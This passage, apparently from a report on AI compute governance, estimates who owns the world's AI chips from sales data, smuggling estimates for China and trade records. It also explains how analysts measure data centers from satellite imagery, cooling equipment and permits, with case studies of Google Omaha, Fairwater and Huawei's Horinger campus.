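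Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a companion dataset on chip components describes how it estimates demand for packaging and memory. It multiplies the number of each chip by the packaging and memory that chip needs, and adds an allowance for failures. It dates the demand about eight weeks before the chips are sold, because they are packaged first. Industry reports put TSMC's packaging capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

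By this estimate, chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025. A chip count 20% higher would have required more packaging than TSMC had, unless reports of its capacity were also well off. A much lower count would also have been suspicious, because TSMC had described the capacity as sold out. The supply of advanced processor wafers provides almost no check on the count. The four designers used only about 10% of that supply in 2025, so they could have produced several times as many chips without running short of wafers.

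The useful chip component to count is the scarce one, which changes over time. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity so fast that the four designers' share of it fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of high-bandwidth memory, however, rose from 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025, partly because each new chip carries much more of it.

Revenue also excludes chips that a company has made but not sold. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies value inventory at cost, so Epoch AI divided the loss by the cost of making an H20 and got 600,000–700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. Reuters reported that Nvidia was also holding about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers if Washington allowed the sales. Those chips had no buyer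 yet, and who got them could depend on export licensing.

### Assigning chips to owners

The buyer in Nvidia's accounts is often a server assembler, such as Foxconn or Dell, which builds the chips into machines for someone else. Customers headquartered in Taiwan provided about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from these customers came from hardware for end customers in the United States and Europe. Treating buyers as owners would attribute hundreds of thousands of chips to the wrong owners.

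Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the Chip Owners dataset begins with what Nvidia tells investors about its end customers. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data center revenue to large cloud companies, a category that seems to include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta. In the quarter ending January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", a category that does include Meta. The earlier group's share had therefore fallen, even though the reported figure barely changed.

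Financial analysts' estimates provide the split between companies. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 give Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. Hyperscalers also seem to pay 5–10% less than other customers, so they get more chips for their money. If they make up a share h of the market and their discount is d, the correction is:

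Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, this adds only 3–6% to their chips.

The split among buyers is much less certain. Epoch AI relies mainly on estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. It rescaled Omdia's figures to fit Bloomberg's total, so the close match between the two shows agreement only about the proportions. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024, whereas Meta had said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000. Omdia may have counted only part of the year, and Meta never confirmed that it had bought that many.

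Epoch AI checks these shares against capital expenditure, the money companies spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, during an AI construction boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to 13%. The change seems sensible, but it rests on a judgment about what Meta probably did, not on purchase records.

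CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, is much easier to measure. It went public in 2025 and disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024, then reported its capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that it held 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 811,000–866,000. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the operating chips by typical rental prices and got revenue of $4.9 billion for 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

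Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of tracked compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (interval 3.1–4.5 million). Google's lead therefore depends on TPUs, the chips whose prices and generations outsiders know least about.

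TPU ownership will also become harder to determine. Epoch AI credits all TPUs to Google through 2025, but Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom. The first gigawatt would be roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone closed a $35 billion financing for this gigawatt in June 2026. Anthropic will presumably use the chips, but investors are paying for them, and an analyst could reasonably list either as the owner.

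### The chips without a named owner

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e), not physical chips. The 15.7 million matches the sum of the hyperscalers' 14.3 million (71% of 20.2 million), CoreWeave's 0.85 million and xAI's 0.55 million. The unit matters because the remaining 4.5 million H100e could be 1.8 million Blackwells or nearly 7 million Trainium2s.

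| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 9.3 | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 | 17% |

Most of the owners in the last row are probably not hiding, and it may be possible to identify them all, though nobody has yet listed them. The row includes dozens of "neoclouds", smaller companies that, like CoreWeave, mainly rent out AI chips. Many belong to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", national projects outside the United States that supplied 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. Tesla has told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training. The pension fund's 50,000 H200s would also be in this row.

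Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the remainder leaves room for hidden facilities. It does, but subtracting the known chips from the total is too imprecise to show whether any exist. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e would be 0.5% of the total, whereas Epoch AI's Nvidia count was off by about 7%. An error of that size across the whole stock would be 1.4 million H100e, enough for fourteen such clusters. A secret cluster also might not be in the remainder, since Microsoft or Amazon could run one for an intelligence agency without changing their totals.

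The count can rule out a much larger secret owner, such as one the size of Google. That owner would need 5 million H100e, but the unassigned total outside China is 3.4 million, and neoclouds that advertise for customers hold much of it.

### What customs records add

Governments usually record goods crossing their borders monthly, so trade data can show movements of hardware sooner than company accounts. But customs categories are too broad to isolate AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade statistics website OEC, uses the code for processors and controllers as a proxy. By that measure, the world imported $304 billion of AI chips in 2023, while Nvidia's data center revenue in roughly the same year was $47.5 billion. Most of the trade under this code must be in other processors, and a chip that crosses several borders on its way into a server can be counted more than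 once.

Re-exports also make it hard to tell from trade data where hardware ends up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier. Malaysia was attracting new data centers, and buyers may have been hurrying to beat an American export rule that was about to take effect. But exports would also surge if Malaysia were a stop on the way to China. The surge is about equally likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

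Comparing both countries' trade records provides stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Honest trade should appear in both countries' records, so the gap is evidence of smuggling, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record where they think the goods are going, so a legal shipment through a third country can also leave a gap.

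Records of individual shipments are more reliable but cover very little of the diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The gap in the Malaysian figures is about 240 times that amount. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

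### Smuggled chips as a source of error

Smuggling barely affects the estimated world total, because Nvidia has already booked the sale, but it causes chips to be counted under the wrong owner. Epoch AI assumes that most smuggled chips are in its "other" category, so any estimate for China has to move them from that category to China's total.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two approaches. The first adds up the diverted or missing hardware alleged in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e, and scales that total up to account for undetected cases, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, which gives a central estimate of 700,000.

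The estimate depends heavily on two cases, which account for about nine-tenths of the alleged hardware. In the larger one, American prosecutors allege that employees of a server maker diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China. The other case is based on press reports. Epoch AI applies discounts for false or exaggerated allegations, then has to guess what proportion of smuggling is detected. Its central guess is 25%, within a range of 10–80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. No one has the data to tell whether chip smuggling is easier or harder to detect than those.

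Other researchers have reached similar totals. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used part of the think tank's model to calculate sales within China. Epoch AI also averaged the results of its two approaches, which made its final interval narrower than the interval from either one. That would be justified if their errors were independent, but some of the same cases appear in both.

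### China's total stock

Chinese companies have bought chips from Nvidia legally, bought them from domestic makers and, in some cases, obtained smuggled ones. Epoch AI's estimates for the main sources are:

| Source | H100e through 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, official sales | 400,000 | not available |
| Huawei, 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| Huawei, 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |
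| Cambricon, 2024 and 2025 | about 35,000 | not available |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Including smuggled chips, China has about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's tracked compute, compared with 6% without them. At the top of the smuggling range, it would have about 2.7 million H100e, just over half of what Google has. Uncertainty about smuggling therefore greatly affects estimates of China's stock but hardly affects the comparison with the American hyperscalers. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

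The interval for Huawei in 2025 looks too narrow. Published estimates of how many Ascend chips were made that year differ fourfold. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 and the investment firm Bernstein 700,000, but the U.S. Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, without processor silicon from TSMC. It prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is more detailed, which is reasonable, but that estimate could still be wrong. If only 200,000 chips were made, and all were Huawei's newer model, they would provide about 160,000 H100e instead of 530,000. Huawei also publishes no 8-bit speed for that model, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed.

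Instead of using sales data, an analyst could add up the clusters known to be in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) does this for its charts of computing capacity but treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound, since coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 is in China, which is close to the 9% above. However, their estimate comes from Epoch AI's own newsletter, so it provides little independent confirmation.

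### How far to trust the count

Chip counts do only moderately well on the first of the five tests, whether the indicator measures control, because they identify who owns the chips but not who uses them. For example, the table of owners has no row for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The known errors range from about 7% for Nvidia's total to nearly 80% for Trainium2, with some estimates too high and others too low. Rankings of owners are often more reliable than their estimated totals. Epoch AI notes that even when two owners' intervals overlap, their order may still be clear, because much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If the estimate of Nvidia's sales is too high, both owners' totals are too high.

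Nvidia books a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, but the servers still have to be assembled, delivered and installed before the chips can run. At CoreWeave, the time between purchase and operation was about three months in early 2025 and five weeks by the end of the year. With compute growing about 2.6-fold a year, even a five-week delay means that about 9% of all the compute ever sold is not running yet, and a three-month delay means about 21%. Ownership shares also go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, equal to about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025.

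Revenue is hard to fake, but the other inputs are less reliable. Companies choose which customers to call hyperscalers, and they can count chips in whichever way gives the more impressive number, as Huang did when he reported 6 million Blackwells rather than 3 million. Buyers who want to stay hidden can use intermediaries, and export controls give some of them a strong reason to do so. The count is therefore least accurate for the owners a government would most like to find, and most accurate for large American companies with nothing to hide from Nvidia.

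The weakest point of these estimates is their lack of independence. Epoch AI's component check starts from its own sales estimates, its ownership dataset divides up the same estimates, and Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures from that dataset. The Federal Reserve's charts also draw on Epoch AI. Similar numbers across these sources would therefore still rest mostly on one research group's reading of company accounts and analysts' reports. Amazon's disclosure about Trainium2 did provide an outside test, and it cut the estimate almost in half.

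## Measuring data centers from images and permits

Chip sales data can show that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but not where that compute is located. The chips are housed in data centers, and large ones are hard to hide because they take up a lot of land, give off a lot of heat, and usually need approval from local officials. An analyst can find a data center, estimate how much power its computers could use, and work out how many chips that power could run.

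Epoch AI's dataset is the most detailed public attempt to measure AI data centers from images and permits. It launched with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By November 30, 2026, it had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within about 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or an operator.

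### Finding and recognizing a site

Most of Epoch AI's searches for data centers begin with company announcements, news reports, commercial databases or social media, which often give only a city or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county on Google Earth and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they discovered Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

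From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features. Cooling units appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building and have no fans. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, is typically a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables. A hospital also has generators and a factory may have a substation, but few other buildings have all three features on this scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

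These features vary by country. For example, substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors. The Federation of American Scientists therefore doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from images unless they already have some idea of where to look.

Satellite images are fairly easy to get. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes a resolution of about 30 centimeters. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

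### Dating the construction

Workers build data centers in a predictable order. They clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and install cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a timeline of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, begins with land clearing in November 2021. The first building was running by April 2024, about six months after it got its roof. The third took about 20 months from foundation to operation, so an observer who sees a new foundation can spot a building well over a year before it starts running.

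Images can also be used to check company announcements. Khazna, a large data center builder in the Gulf, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found disturbed ground in an image from the day before, so the claim was true. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped. Khazna first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

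A finished building may still be idle. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center that had a reported startup date of October 2025 and a roof covered in cooling units. Thermal images from a drone showed that the units were uniformly cold. SynMax sells such surveys, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary pictures can mislead, but a cold roof is strong evidence that a data center isn't running.

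### From cooling to power

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

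Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. With an illustrative overhead of 1.1, a building with 40 chillers of 2 MW each could support 40 × 2 ÷ 1.1 = 73 MW of IT power, about what the pension fund's cluster needs. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI sets the peak PUE at 1.2 when a hyperscaler (Amazon or Google, for example) runs the site, and at 1.4 when anyone else does.

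Google's Omaha site provides one of the few direct tests. Epoch AI reports that its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A state permit gives the flow of water through the site's towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

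The two figures differ by less than 1%, but they may not describe the same equipment. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 14 towers, seven at each of two buildings, and the flow of 144,480 gallons is their combined total. Seven towers would have half that flow and could remove only 106 MW of heat. Either Epoch AI's 210.5 MW also covers both buildings and its description left one out, or the model was wrong by a factor of two.

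Other evidence suggests a mistake in the description. Epoch AI puts each building's IT power at 79 MW, which is plausible with 106 MW of cooling but far too low with 210 MW. The backup generators also fit the smaller figure. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy lists 81 large diesel engines, which would burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW at full power. If they are 40% efficient, they can supply about 236 MW of electricity. Two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each would need about 190 MW in total, leaving some spare engines, whereas two buildings twice that size would need about 380 MW.

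### From power to chips

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power that each installed chip requires:

Chips = IT power ÷ power per installed chip

Power per installed chip = chip power × server overhead × IT overhead

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining IT equipment. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the server overhead raises that to about 1,275 watts. Multiplying by 1.14 gives the 1,453 watts used for each of the pension fund's chips.

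An image of a roof doesn't show which chips are underneath. Epoch AI usually infers the type from its estimates of what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. The estimates and projections in Epoch AI's Omaha timeline show how much this matters:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
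| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would use the same power as the first but have ten times the compute. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the data center industry, raised this problem in 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that images reveal little about the number or type of chips, or about power consumption. Epoch AI's cooling model partly addresses the problem of estimating power consumption, but not that of identifying chip type.

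This also makes the site estimates only partly independent of the chip counts. The power figures come from images and permits, but the compute figures draw partly on the sales data. In turn, Epoch AI bases its count of xAI's chips on xAI's data centers, and its count of Amazon's chips partly on Amazon's data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data for its site estimates, to avoid circular reasoning.

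Companies sometimes disclose the number of chips in a data center, and Epoch AI can then calculate the power from that number. It trusts this method more than its cooling model. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, its six estimates of total power, based on company reports, cooling and chips, range from 139 to 190 MW per building. It settled on 147 MW.

### What permits and tax agreements reveal

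An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, even if it rarely runs them. The permit lists the number and size of the generators. Companies often buy enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can be used to estimate the site's power. Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI data centers, where the total may be an underestimate. Gas turbines need an air permit too. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the address, the owner, and the number of planned buildings.

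Building and planning documents describe a data center's structure. When Google announced its Omaha investment, it offered few details about size, but the Omaha Daily Record found in government planning documents that the site would cover 1.4 million square feet, rise no higher than four stories, and have its own switchyard. Water permits can help identify the cooling system, but low water use doesn't imply a small site. Microsoft's huge Fairwater site in Wisconsin fills its main cooling loop once, during construction, and then recirculates the water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*.

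Tax agreements are another source. They are likely to identify the company and describe the investment, because a local government that gives up revenue to attract a data center usually wants a written commitment in return. Epoch AI used one as a source on Goodnight, a data center built by the developer Crusoe.

An outsider often can't tell from the name on a permit which company is behind a data center. The Omaha notices list the applicant as Westwood Solutions LLC and don't mention Google. 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha* linked the two using city documents, in which Westwood represented Google in a request to rezone 187 more acres. In nearby Papillion, the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy published a data center notice for Raven Northbrook LLC, and the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment published one for Fireball Group, LLC.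 Neither name identifies a technology company. A company may pay less for farmland if it buys through a subsidiary whose name the seller doesn't recognize.

Stray details in permit documents can be weak evidence of who owns a data center. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's fact sheet for Westwood refers at one point to "Fireball", apparently left over from another permit. Officials probably reuse text from one data center permit to the next whoever the owners are, so the leftover name is not much more likely to appear if the two sites have the same owner than if they don't. Property and incorporation records would be much better evidence.

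### When plans change

A permit records what a company may build. Companies have reason to request more than they are sure to need, because revising a permit later takes time. In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed in *Westwood Solutions LLC* to allow 76 more main backup generators and 24 more cooling towers at the Omaha site. If the new towers are like the old ones, they could remove about 363 MW of heat, enough for roughly three more buildings. Epoch AI also expects three buildings beyond the first two, mostly because workers have cleared enough land. Plans can also shrink. The Papillion notice from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy proposed removing eight generators from Raven Northbrook's permit.

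Companies sometimes build more than their permits allow. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

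Construction can also stop and start again with a different design. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* quotes the company as saying it was evaluating the project's scope and recent changes in technology. Images in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* show that by May 2026 workers had regraded the land for a new layout of nine buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that the site's IT power will grow from 369 MW to 2,263 MW by mid-2028. The pause was therefore not a sign that Microsoft was retreating. At Abilene, however, OpenAI did pull out of a planned expansion, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports.

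Forecasts of opening dates are correspondingly uncertain. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Meta's Prometheus would pass 1,000 MW of total facility power in May 2026. In November 2026, it estimated the site's IT power at 676 MW, which is only about 950 MW for the whole facility even with an overhead of 1.4. Its forecast for Colossus 2, xAI's newer Memphis site, was much closer. It predicted that the site would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its estimate at the end of that November was 1.475 million.

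### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Data centers are harder to measure in China than in the United States, where permits, news coverage and executives' public statements provide evidence. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia mostly from satellite images.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, so size alone can't show which ones hold AI chips, but cooling equipment is more informative. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Buildings in the other zones had many more units. Modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone. That left four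 apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model estimated their combined IT capacity at 286 MW.

Cottier and Bye then had to decide which buildings were running. Many satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored "ghosts" in the image. Water vapor above a cooling tower is another sign. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the dates and running totals:

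| Building | Start of operation | Main evidence | Total IT power | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | Moving fans, later vapor | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | Moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (estimated) | Local completion filing in September | 216 MW | 104,000 |

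Each date marks the first image with enough evidence that a building was operating, so the building may have started somewhat earlier. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and there was no vapor, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as operating.

The total of 216 MW is lower than the 286 MW from the cooling model, apparently because Epoch AI assumes that only 76% of the racks are in use (286 × 0.76 = 217). That is the reported rate for the surrounding district, so it is a weak assumption for a single campus. If the three running buildings were full, they would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

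Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay before installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 113,000 in all. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the newer chips provide nearly all of the 81,000 H100e. The 90% credible interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because errors in the cooling, occupancy and chip estimates can compound.

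The comparison with the largest American site is more reliable than the estimate itself. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of Colossus 2, which matches Epoch AI's November 27 figure of 1.112 million H100e for Colossus 2. Within three days Epoch AI had raised that figure to 1.475 million, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Even at 141,000 H100e, the top of its interval, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute. Less efficient chips explain part of the gap, since Horinger needs about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with about 830 for Nvidia's GB200.

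As a check, Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with Huawei's total sales and found that it would have used about 11% of all 910C chips, which seems reasonable for one of the company's main sites. But the chip types came from the same sales estimates, so this shows only that the numbers are consistent. The buildings may also help show how many chips Huawei makes, which is disputed. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100e, which would take about 160,000 910Cs. Together the two sites would hold more than the 200,000 chips that the U.S. Commerce Department thought Huawei could make in 2025. But some of the chips could date from other years, and nobody outside has confirmed that the racks hold Huawei chips rather than smuggled Nvidia chips.

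One campus also can't show how much data center capacity China has. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. They mapped over 1,000 facilities, used for all kinds of computing, with a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. Horinger's four AI buildings would be about 1% of that total.

### Errors in the power estimates

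Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71–140 MW. In the few cases with a reference figure, the cooling model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that figure. These results overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used the same cases to adjust it. Manufacturers' specifications suggest errors could be as large as a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

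The worst known mistake came from misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Fairwater, it mistook the large fans outside for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan. Tom's Hardware reports that the site has 172 fans, each 20 feet across. The permit for Omaha implies about 7.6 MW per cooling tower fan, and Fairwater's fans have about 23% more area. Treating them as cooling tower fans would therefore give 172 × 7.6 × 1.23, or about 1,600 MW, close to the first estimate. Epoch AI now estimates 369 MW of IT power.

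Fairwater's number was absurd enough for someone to notice, but an error of a factor of two at an unfamiliar site might go unnoticed. The same misidentification could also affect every site with that design.

Amazon, one of the largest chip owners, has many buildings of a standard design that Epoch AI says can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch's cooling model, the best method for measuring data centers, doesn't work on these buildings. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

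Epoch AI estimates that its dataset included 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret. The dataset concentrates on large sites and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024, and the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a great deal of compute. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, also don't put their permits online.

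### Small sites and hidden ones

Detection gets much harder as sites get smaller. Joshua Clymer built a classifier in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it caught every facility in its sample above 10 MW and none below. The four it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and at least one was a small university cluster. Four misses are too few to fix a threshold, and a better classifier might find smaller sites, but the pattern fits what is visible from above:

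| Size | Approximate power | Usual cooling | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100e could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,000 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of them would stand out. A facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container.

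Even a classifier that catches every large site can flag too many ordinary buildings to be useful. If it searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335–1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so perhaps half or more of the flagged buildings would be false alarms, and someone would have to check each flagged building by other means.

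The same threshold in megawatts also allows more compute every year. With H100s, 10 MW supports roughly 7,000–10,000 H100e, depending on how much equipment the figure includes. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building, it would support about 50,000 H100e. A future site too small for Clymer's classifier could therefore have several times as much compute as a site of that size could have today.

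All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. An owner can spend money to make a site less conspicuous, which is easier for a small site because there is less heat, power and construction to explain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that public methods miss. A hidden site of 100,000 H100e would have more compute than the running buildings at Horinger, but less than a tenth of Colossus 2's.

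### Whose work is inside

Cooling equipment is expensive and difficult to fake, so good images of a data center are better evidence of working capacity than a press release. But images of the outside of a building don't show who rents the chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of a data center, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the facility or how much of it they use.

Epoch AI is uncertain who uses the chips at some of the sites it describes. It gives Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. It considers OpenAI and Microsoft the likely users of Fairwater, while its satellite viewer lists only OpenAI. Whether Microsoft also uses the site's 446,000 H100e could matter a great deal, and photographs cannot show it. For Bayin Ulanqab, Epoch AI gives an estimate of 221 MW, a probable chip type, and a projection for 2027, but can say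 only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

It would be just as hard to tell from outside who was using the pension fund's cluster. A satellite image could show enough cooling equipment for 73 MW, and a permit might name the operator or one of its subsidiaries, but neither would identify the developer running its model there.

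## Reading energy contracts and grid filings

Developers have to arrange a data center's power years before satellites can photograph its roof, and doing so produces documents. Charles Reeves had to piece together the Urals grid from a magazine photograph, but an American analyst today can often download a project's plans from a regulator's website. However, companies build only a small part of what they request, and the company that will use the chips often signs none of these documents.

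### From connection request to measured load

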